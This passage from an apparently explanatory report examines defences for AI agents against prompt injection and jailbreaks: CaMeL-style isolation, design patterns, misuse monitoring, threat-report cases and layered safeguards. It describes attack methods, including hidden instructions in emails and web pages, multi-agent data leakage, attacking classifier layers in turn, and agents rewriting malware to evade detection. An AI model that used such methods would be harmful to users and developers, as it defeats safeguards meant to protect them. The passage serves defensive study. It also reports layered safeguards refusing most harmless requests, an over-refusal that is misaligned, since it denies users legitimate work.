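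A policy that lets documents go only to trusted addresses would require the assistant to ask the user before sending anything to an address from the notes. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the malicious text is, because no model makes the decision.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, bank and travel service. The first version of their paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, the figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

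Other groups have since confirmed that CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks on this benchmark, but they measured much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) used the full set of ordinary tasks, as did *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks.

| Test | Attacks that beat CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
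|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% with the paper's own defence |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 25% | 59% with no defence |
| Garby and colleagues | None in the completed runs | 37.5% | About twice as many with CaMeL's policy checks off |

Each of the three papers proposes a rival to CaMeL and tests CaMeL with models or software that its developers had not tuned it for. With one of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, CaMeL failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts. Stronger models would probably fail less often. But even a more capable model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids, which is why turning on the policy checks halved the completion rate in the banking test.

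Low attack rates can also be misleading, because an agent that stops early is unlikely to carry out the attacker's instructions but is also of little use to its owner. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but did not complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent had used at most two tools before it stopped.

The banking test helps separate the effects of the fixed plan and the labels. In 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task did not involve, such as a money transfer when the user had asked for a summary of recent payments. A plan written in advance generally stops these attacks without any labels. In the other 47 combinations, the plan already included the tool the attacker needed, so the system also had to control what data went into that tool.

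A system's security depends partly on who writes its rules. In a factory, an engineer writes the allow-list before any attack begins. Progent, another defence that Xu and colleagues tested, has the agent's own model write a list of permitted actions and update it after each tool call. It let through 676 of the 13,935 attacks. Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, uses fixed code to check that the user's request names every recipient, amount and destination. No attack succeeded against it, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

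### Where the boundary has gaps

CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals without copying it. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so CaMeL doesn't label the mark as depending on the balance. An email that the program sends only to rich customers' contacts would then reveal something about a secret balance. Garby and colleagues found this gap and built a system with a computer-checked proof that rules it out. But the attacker doesn't write CaMeL's programs, so they could exploit the gap only if the privileged model wrote a program with this flaw.

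A more practical problem arises when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL, with no extra policies. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and hid a malicious instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to Julie.

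The heat plant had a similar weakness, because it trusted whatever arrived through a partner's connection. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the weakness in their system by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. Across a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected individually, and never with the fix.

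Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate because they normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

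An attacker could not add steps to these plans, but could influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices. Policies are little help here. A rule can restrict a specific action such as "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, and might be to log the user in or delete a file.

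The command line poses a similar problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that use a command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks on any of five models. One likely reason is that a command line can do almost anything, so permission to use it is hard to limit. The result applies only to the paper's own adaptation of CaMeL.

### Agents that do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that untrusted text that an agent reads cannot trigger a harmful action. Their six patterns include the dual LLM design and a general version of CaMeL.

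| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
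| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data | Falsify values in the program, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before writing the final answer | Influence the first step but not the wording of the answer |

The patterns range from strict to flexible. A customer-service bot that can only link to an order or the password page can use an action selector, which makes it very secure. An assistant that searches for invoices has to look inside files, so map-reduce suits it better. A malicious file could still be mistaken for an invoice, but it could not make the assistant send other files to an attacker.

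### An assistant that reads and sends mail

Suppose an email assistant has to forward the flight number from the latest travel itinerary to the user's partner, but a stranger has sent a fake itinerary containing an instruction to reply with the sales figures. An ordinary agent may follow that instruction.

In a system like CaMeL, the privileged model first writes something like this:

```
itinerary = search_mail("latest travel itinerary")
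flight = quarantined_model("Find the flight number", itinerary)
send_mail(to=partner, body=flight)
```

The stranger's message reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot search or send anything. No line of the program looks up the sales figures or writes to the stranger, and the message cannot add one. The stranger can still control the value of "flight", and might use it to send the partner a link to a fraudulent website. If the interpreter accepts only an airline code followed by a few digits, the stranger can at worst cause the partner to meet the wrong plane.

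Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting". If the sender is the attacker, an assistant that follows this request will search the user's private mail for whatever the attacker wants and send it to them. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because the attack needs the same steps as the legitimate task.

The developer could forbid the assistant from sending private mail to outsiders, but then the assistant could not do its job. Instead, the developer could have the user review each reply before it is sent. A careful user would notice the sales figures in plain text, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a malicious message could make the assistant hide them in invisible characters. Ordinary software can remove these characters. Keeping users careful is harder, because people who must approve many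 actions tend to start approving everything, a danger that Willison also raises.

A better compromise may be to apply David C's rule to the data as well as the tools. When answering a sender, the assistant could search only messages that the sender had sent or received. It could then remind a supplier of an agreed delivery date, but a stranger would learn nothing new. Only requests for other information would need the user's approval, so approvals should at least be rarer.

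No policy can fully protect a user who asks an agent to follow someone else's instructions. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases.

### Harm through tools and harm in the answer

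Isolation helps more against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. How much it helps depends partly on who the attacker is, but mostly on whether the harm comes through a tool or is in the answer itself.

| | Harm through a tool | Harm in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A third party attacks | A stranger's email makes an assistant send out the sales figures. Isolation helps a lot. | A hotel's review makes an assistant recommend that hotel. Isolation helps little. |
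| The user attacks | A customer gets a shop's chatbot to return someone else's order. Isolation helps a lot. | A criminal gets a model to write a working exploit. Isolation helps little. |

The shop can prevent the false return without making its chatbot harder to trick. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest requiring the customer to log in and letting the chatbot reach only that customer's orders. The hotel case shows that isolation doesn't prevent every prompt injection. Xu and colleagues left 20 AgentDojo cases out of their attack count because the attacker wanted only to add a sentence to the final answer, which CapLite does not try to prevent.

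When the user is the criminal, the designs in this section have no boundary to enforce. As Tallam and Miller point out, CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is harmless. A jailbreak therefore goes straight to the privileged model, and the exploit goes back to the user who asked for it. David C's rule, which drops the model's privileges to the user's, does not help either, because the user is allowed to read the answer.

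Isolation can still make some misuse harder. A jailbroken agent without internet access cannot break into a company's network itself, so the attacker has to copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere. That may stop someone who depends on the agent to do all the work, but it would delay a skilled attacker only a little. To keep dangerous answers from a skilled attacker, a developer has to block them, remove the ability from the model or control who can use the model.

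## Monitoring and response

When filters and isolation fail, the owner of a flawed component has to notice the attack and stop it. In the tank factory, an alarm might sound when the pump receives an unusual command, and an operator would switch the pump off by hand. Language model developers likewise search their records for signs of misuse and ban the accounts responsible.

### Learning what a controller normally does

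Monitoring suits old controllers because they do so little. The factory's workstation might read the water level once a second, start the pump when the level is low and stop it when the tank is full. A monitoring device can analyze a copy of this traffic for a few days and record which messages occur and in what order. After that it raises an alarm at anything else, such as a command from an unfamiliar machine. The device doesn't require a list of known attacks, and because it handles only copies, it cannot delay the plant's messages.

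McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, tested four commercial monitoring products on two laboratory systems, a pair of robots that load machines and a simulated chemical plant. The test events included someone loading an unauthorised program into a controller, but also a broken door sensor and a rise in temperature. Such products look for signs that something has gone wrong, so they can detect attacks that nobody has seen before, but they also detect many ordinary breakdowns.

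Real plants are less regular than the tank. Markman, Wool and Cardenas (2018), in *Temporal Phase Shifts in SCADA Networks*, studied one day of traffic at a large American water treatment plant, about 69 million packets over 935 channels between control computers and controllers. Only 28% of the channels had a clear cycle, although an earlier method had assumed that each channel repeats a single fixed one. Markman and colleagues found that the control computers send their queries in short bursts, and that many channels switch abruptly from one pattern to another during the day. A model that allowed for both explained 98.9% of the queries.

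If about half the packets were queries, the unexplained 1.1% of queries would come to some 380,000 a day. Nearly all of these were familiar messages that arrived out of order or more than once, and only about 0.01% of all queries (roughly 3,400 a day) were of a kind new to the model. If a plant raised alarms only for the new kind, it would miss an attacker who used familiar messages. Markman and colleagues mention a steam pipe with two valves, where commands to open one and close the other are each legitimate but can be dangerous in the wrong order.

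The 98.9% also depended on training the model on samples from the whole day. When trained on only the first third, it explained 88.2% of the rest. Operators therefore need to train the model over a period long enough to include night shifts and maintenance, and they have to trust that no intruder is already active during that time. Markman and colleagues had not yet tested the model during a real attack.

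An alarm does not show whether an attacker or a fault caused it. Stouffer and colleagues therefore want people who know the plant to help interpret alarms. For example, an engineer may recognize the monthly pump test in a burst of commands that a security analyst cannot explain.

### Four conditions for relying on monitoring

Monitoring can replace prevention only if:

1. the defender can see the harmful activity;
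2. normal behaviour is predictable enough for that activity to stand out;
3. detection comes before the harm;
4. someone can act on the alarm.

The tank can meet all four conditions. The attacker's command has to cross the network, it differs from the routine traffic, the water takes time to rise, and an operator can cut the power. But if the tank overflows ten minutes after the alarm and the nearest operator is twenty minutes away, the operator will arrive too late to prevent the flood. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners of remote equipment to set alarms early enough to allow for the response time, so this factory should set its alarm to go off at a lower water level.

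Model misuse meets the conditions less well. A developer who hosts a model can log every prompt and answer, which reveals far more than a factory can learn about an intruder's plans. But the logs don't show what happens after the conversation. If a criminal asks for a polite letter from a bank, the developer can read the letter but can't see that the criminal sends it to a pensioner. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a stranger's computer.

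Predictability is the weakest point, because conversations vary without limit and a request that nobody has made before is normal. Narrow agents are easier to monitor. If an email assistant usually runs one search and sends one message, fifty searches for "password" would stand out. David C recommends that developers of such systems work out what normal use looks like and log tool calls as well as the model's inputs and outputs.

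Whether detection comes in time depends on the crime. A scammer may need the model every day for months, while someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need it for an afternoon and build the weapon a year later. The delay doesn't necessarily help, because the developer has no record of what the person does offline. Developers can close an account in seconds, but this does not remove what the user has already learned or stolen.

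Defenders have one advantage because attackers usually need many attempts. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, made about 53,000 attempts for each serious jailbreak. An ordinary customer with thousands of blocked requests would stand out. David C expects the same of prompt injection, where an attacker will probably have to refine the hidden instructions and may cause a series of failed tool calls while doing so.

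### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are malicious.

The detector wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, but innocent conversations are so much more common that false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If the developer banned every flagged user, about 99 in 100 bans would be unjust. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, they would need about 840 hours to review them all.

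A second check on only the flagged conversations can make the alerts usable. Suppose it also catches 95% of the malicious conversations that reach it.

| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| After the detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a check that wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After a check that wrongly confirms half of them | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

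With the better check, staff have 190 alerts to read, which takes about 16 hours, but five more attacks are missed. The last row shows what might happen if the check is a similar classifier with similar training, because if one mistakenly flags a chemistry student's question, the other probably will too. A check that uses different evidence, such as the account's history, should do better.

Counting alerts by account also helps, because attackers try repeatedly. Suppose each account holds 20 conversations, and the 100 malicious ones belong to five attackers. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three alerts, it will almost certainly find all five attackers. If false alarms fell at random, it would also investigate fewer than one innocent account on average. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain accounts, such as that of a security consultant who may trigger the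 detector every working day. An attacker who opened 100 accounts and used each for a single malicious conversation would almost certainly escape.

### Bans, identity checks and bounties

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles suspicious cases. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and share relevant findings with governments and other companies. Much of the searching can be done offline, after the conversations have ended. Offline analysis can compare weeks of activity and use methods that are too slow for a real-time classifier, which has to decide while the user waits.

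A banned user can try to open another account. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. OpenAI banned the operation's accounts in 2026 and blocked new registrations.

Identity checks make it harder for removed users to return, and they suit sensitive uses best because fewer people have to go through them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations. It had no comparable check on Fable 5's general users, which is why the suspension in June was complete.

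Criminals can get around identity checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that lured people to imitation verification pages connected to a real service. The victims verified their real identities, and the group took over the verified sessions. The same method could presumably work against an AI company.

Developers also ask outsiders to report jailbreaks before criminals exploit them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme, in addition to its paid tests, for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. The company was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and planned to use severity scores to decide which reports need the fastest response.

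### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

A report is useful only if the developer can quickly turn it into a defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They argued that this might be more realistic than building a defence that never fails, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

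They tested six jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each with a classifier that screened prompts. Their most successful method had four steps:

1. Take one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request.
3. Retrain the classifier on the imitations and on ordinary users' prompts.
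4. Set the blocking threshold so that refusals of innocent prompts stay about the same.

The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold for altered versions, such as requests disguised in a different code. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on copies of the original examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Another method, in which a model wrote text patterns to block, worked well against the original strategies but much worse against the altered versions, for the same reason that a network filter built around one exploit can miss the next.

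The study assumed that the developer would recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hard part of monitoring. Peng and colleagues also chose the altered versions in advance, and acknowledge that attackers who understand a rapid-response system may design attacks to evade it.

Later cases confirm that developers can respond quickly. OpenAI had a fix for ChatGPT Agent in one day, and Anthropic had its new Fable 5 classifier less than three weeks after the export controls began. That classifier's success rate covers only the reported technique, so it is more comparable to the study's 240-fold result than to its result for altered attacks. The classifier also produces extra false alarms, which barely appeared in the 2024 experiment.

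Attackers can automate their response as well. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until it escaped detection. A defender who takes a day to respond may therefore gain only a few hours before the attackers adapt.

### What developers caught, and how late

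Developers' threat reports are the best public evidence of how well monitoring works in practice. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described criminals who used its models for romance scams, fake identities and a shop for stolen payment cards. That November, it reported a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, it was finding that state agencies, criminal groups and individuals used the same approach.

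Several of the 2026 cases involved stolen *API keys*, codes that let a customer's software use the model and charge the customer's account.

| Who used Claude | What they did | How long, or how fast |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking activist | Broke into websites and other systems linked to European politics, and took about 140,000 records that included political opinions | A month, entirely on stolen keys |
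| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stole companies' data and demanded payment | One stolen key in use for about three weeks; one theft within hours of first access |
| The group behind the imitation verification pages | Attacked about 30 AI companies | About four days |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Looked for flaws in security products and network equipment, and attacked about 50 organisations | More than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |

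Anthropic disrupted all four operations, but each had already broken into at least one organisation because attackers can move faster than a model developer detects them. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the model developer notices such a user after three weeks, a ban is too late for that victim but may still protect the next one.

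The stolen keys also hid the attackers. The activist switched among them so that malicious requests mixed with the legitimate owners' requests, and a software company's normal traffic may well include a lot of code and debugging. Closing such an account would punish the victim, so the developer has to get the owner to replace the key.

Influence campaigns are slower, which gives investigators more time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators looking into AI-written social media posts found a much larger operation, which included a supposed expert community in Israel and copied academic work. The operation seems to have reached only small audiences. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported bans on two groups of accounts, probably from China. One group had produced comments and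 images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills.

Banning accounts may leave most of a campaign intact. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Russian and Iranian campaigns whose accounts the company banned in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research, which they could continue without ChatGPT.

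None of these reports can show what share of misuse the developers catch, because nobody knows how much they miss. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable and says they are not typical. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models, as one would expect if their stronger safeguards work. But the report covers activity only up to August 2026, when Fable 5 had been on general release for about two months.

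### Scattered accounts, private records and single answers

The one case of copying is part of a wider problem called *distillation*, in which someone trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which would be normal for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts to see the campaign.

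A campaign of that size is hard to hide completely. But a criminal who needs only 200 answers could spread the requests over 50 accounts and several companies' models, and no single developer would have a record of them all. The activist's software already had several AI models check one another's findings. Developers can share warnings, but to recognise the campaign from its content they might also have to share customers' conversations.

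Privacy limits monitoring even within one company. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, its investigators cannot connect requests that an attacker spread over six months. Keeping the logs longer means storing more of what innocent people have written about their health, marriages and employers. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a firm that collects monitoring data from many organisations may become a target itself, and a developer's archive of conversations would be at least as tempting. Staff also have to read some of the conversations the detector flags. In the earlier example, the better second check would cut the innocent conversations they read from about 10,000 to 100, which protects privacy as well as saving time.

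Longer logs and more cooperation don't help if one answer is enough to cause the harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time. Many cyberattacks meet the second condition because the intruder keeps using the model as the attack proceeds, so a ban on the second day can prevent some of the damage. But if a single answer gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, they keep that answer even if the developer detects the jailbreak within a minute, bans them and retrains the classifier by evening.

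## How far layers of defence add up

A developer can combine safety training, classifiers, monitoring and limits on tools, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. Anthropic relies on it for Fable 5, arguing that no single safeguard is perfect but that the safeguards together make the model very difficult to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it a core principle of risk management and finds that developers increasingly use several layers of safeguards, although attackers still succeed at a high rate.

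The arithmetic makes layers look very powerful. If three layers each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

5% × 5% × 5% = 0.0125%

or one in 8,000. But this multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If one disguise fools all three layers, the second and third add nothing against it.

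### One cause, several failures

Suppose the tank factory fits a second float valve of the same make as the first. Mineral deposits in the water could jam both in the same month. This would be a *common-cause failure*, which Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a shared cause.

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems often estimate the effect with the *beta-factor model*. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

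λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures that affect all the components at once. If β is a tenth, each of the three layers misses 4.5% of attacks on its own account and 0.5% for the shared reason. The combined miss rate is then about

0.5% + (4.5%)³ ≈ 0.51%

or one attack in about 200, some forty times the rate for independent layers.

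| Number of layers | Attacks missed if the layers are independent | Attacks missed if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

A fourth layer barely helps, because nearly every attack that still gets through does so for a reason common to all the layers. Halving β would stop far more attacks than adding that layer.

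A β of a tenth is not pessimistic by industrial standards. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11–20% for equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had assumed 5–7%. The shared causes included poorly chosen materials, corrosion and faulty maintenance procedures. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given type of equipment and others had many, so an average β may be badly wrong for a particular site.

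The model also understates the danger from an attacker, who, unlike corrosion in a set of valves, searches for ways to defeat every layer. Even someone who tried 200 prompts at random would have a 64% chance of at least one success against the three layers with a shared cause of failure, compared with 2.5% against independent ones. A real attacker learns from each failure and can reuse each success. Once they find a prompt that exploits the shared weakness, it will keep getting past all three layers until someone changes them.

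### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get independent layers by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 aircraft, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

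In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

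Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

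The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Copying within a class is unlikely to explain this, because the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

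Knight and Leveson tested only one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the gain in reliability might be smaller than if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions were useless.

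Independence is also hard to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Even for the three layers in the example, testers would need to run about 24,000 representative attacks, with none succeeding, to show with 95% confidence that the layers together miss fewer than one in 8,000.

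### Attacking the layers in turn

Independent layers can still be weak if an attacker can tell which one stopped an attempt. A lock with three dials of 20 positions has 8,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief needs at most 60 tries, because they can solve one dial at a time.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, showed in *STACK* that something similar can happen with language models. They used one classifier to screen requests to an open-weight model and another to screen its answers. They made the test easy for the defender by letting the classifiers refuse 15% of innocent requests, far too many for most products.

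The best ordinary attack on the layered pipeline succeeded on none of a set of clearly harmful requests. When the researchers attacked the layers in turn and combined the results, they succeeded on 71% of the requests. An attack developed mainly on a substitute pipeline still succeeded on 33%. The 0% result measured how the pipeline handled attacks designed for a model without such layers. Similarly, the first Rowhammer tests on DDR4 memory used attacks that ignored its built-in filter.

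The attack targeted each layer separately, so these results don't show that the classifiers shared a weakness. The classifiers were also small and checked an answer only once it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues expect the attack from the substitute pipeline to fail against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. But they also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time.

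Developers can make it harder for attackers to tell which layer blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals from every layer look the same. They also suggest running a request through all the layers even after one has blocked it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did.

### Measuring the overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. One check compared the text of each action against 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows results for 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

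| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second language model caught only about half of what the first had missed. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Under a stricter count that treats referring an action to a human as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1.

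A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to a stack. Yang added rules for cloud computing that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the rules and three judges together caught no more than before, because the judges already caught the cases the new rules covered.

The result for fixed rules needs some caution. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set. On another team's data, their failures overlapped much more with the judges', and Yang does not claim to have shown that rules and judges fail independently. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

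Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks that adapted to the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and attacked them first separately and then together. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

| Safeguards | Success predicted from separate tests | Measured success | Success against the best single safeguard |
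|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the main classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Six layers together gave much less protection than one good classifier. Four of the six let nearly every attack prompt through unchanged. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone. Even the main classifier's strength depended on the attack, since a different method raised the success rate against it from 3% to 19%.

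Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two safeguards failed on the same harmful requests about as often as two runs of the attack on the unprotected model succeeded on the same requests. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so it does not prove that the safeguards share a technical flaw. Knight and Leveson gave a similar explanation for their programmers' shared mistakes.

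There is less public evidence about commercial systems. In tests in July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recommends screening requests, reasoning and answers, since each layer can catch attacks that another misses. But it tested finished products, so its results don't show how far their layers overlap. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to measuring this. Their probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data. A different source of evidence may therefore matter as much as different training, but they tested this only on old jailbreaks.

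### Which layers are likely to fail together

Safety training and classifiers probably miss the same attacks most often when one company builds both from similar models and data. If neither was built using examples of a certain disguise for harmful requests, that disguise may get past both. Yang's results suggest that buying the classifier from another company is unlikely to solve this.

Other protections do not depend on recognising a harmful request. If a rule lets an email assistant write only to addresses the user has named, it works however persuasive a stranger's message is. An identity check can keep out a banned customer whose prompts would have fooled every classifier. A human reviewer can call a company to ask whether it hired the person who wants help breaking into its network.

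But protections of different kinds can still have a cause of failure in common.

| Protections | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Safety training and a classifier | A disguise that neither has learned to recognise |
| Identity checks and account bans | A supply of stolen accounts that have already passed the checks |
| A classifier and human review of its alerts | Any attack that the classifier misses, because no alert reaches the reviewer |
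| A classifier and a fixed limit on an agent's tools | A mistake by an administrator who can switch off both |

Human review is easy to mistake for a separate layer of defence when it depends on a classifier. If staff read only the conversations that the classifier flags, they can correct its false alarms but cannot catch the attacks it misses. Their review adds a separate layer against those attacks only if they also see conversations chosen another way, such as through random sampling or reports from victims. The network segments at many of the Polish wind and solar farms had a similar weakness, because they all depended on a single device.

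### What overlapping layers still achieve

Safeguards can still be useful when they aren't independent. In the beta-factor example, three layers with a shared weakness cut the miss rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, and that correlation only reduces the gain.

Layers can also make an attack take more time and effort. The 71% attack in *STACK* took about 500 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. It also worked less well on the unprotected model than the ordinary attack, because the parts that fooled the classifiers interfered with the rest. Each extra attempt also gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect the attack. This supports Anthropic's view that layers make jailbreaks require more resources and limit the damage from those that succeed. However, the attack from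 the substitute pipeline took only 15 hours of computing and needed at most 40 attempts per request on the real system.

Extra layers also block more harmless requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, Vicuna-7B refused 8% of harmless requests on its own, 26% with the main classifier, and 83% with all seven safeguards, including many that no single safeguard would have refused. Adding the other six safeguards to the classifier lowered the attack's success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Anyone running that model would do better to use only the classifier.

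## Measuring the risk that remains

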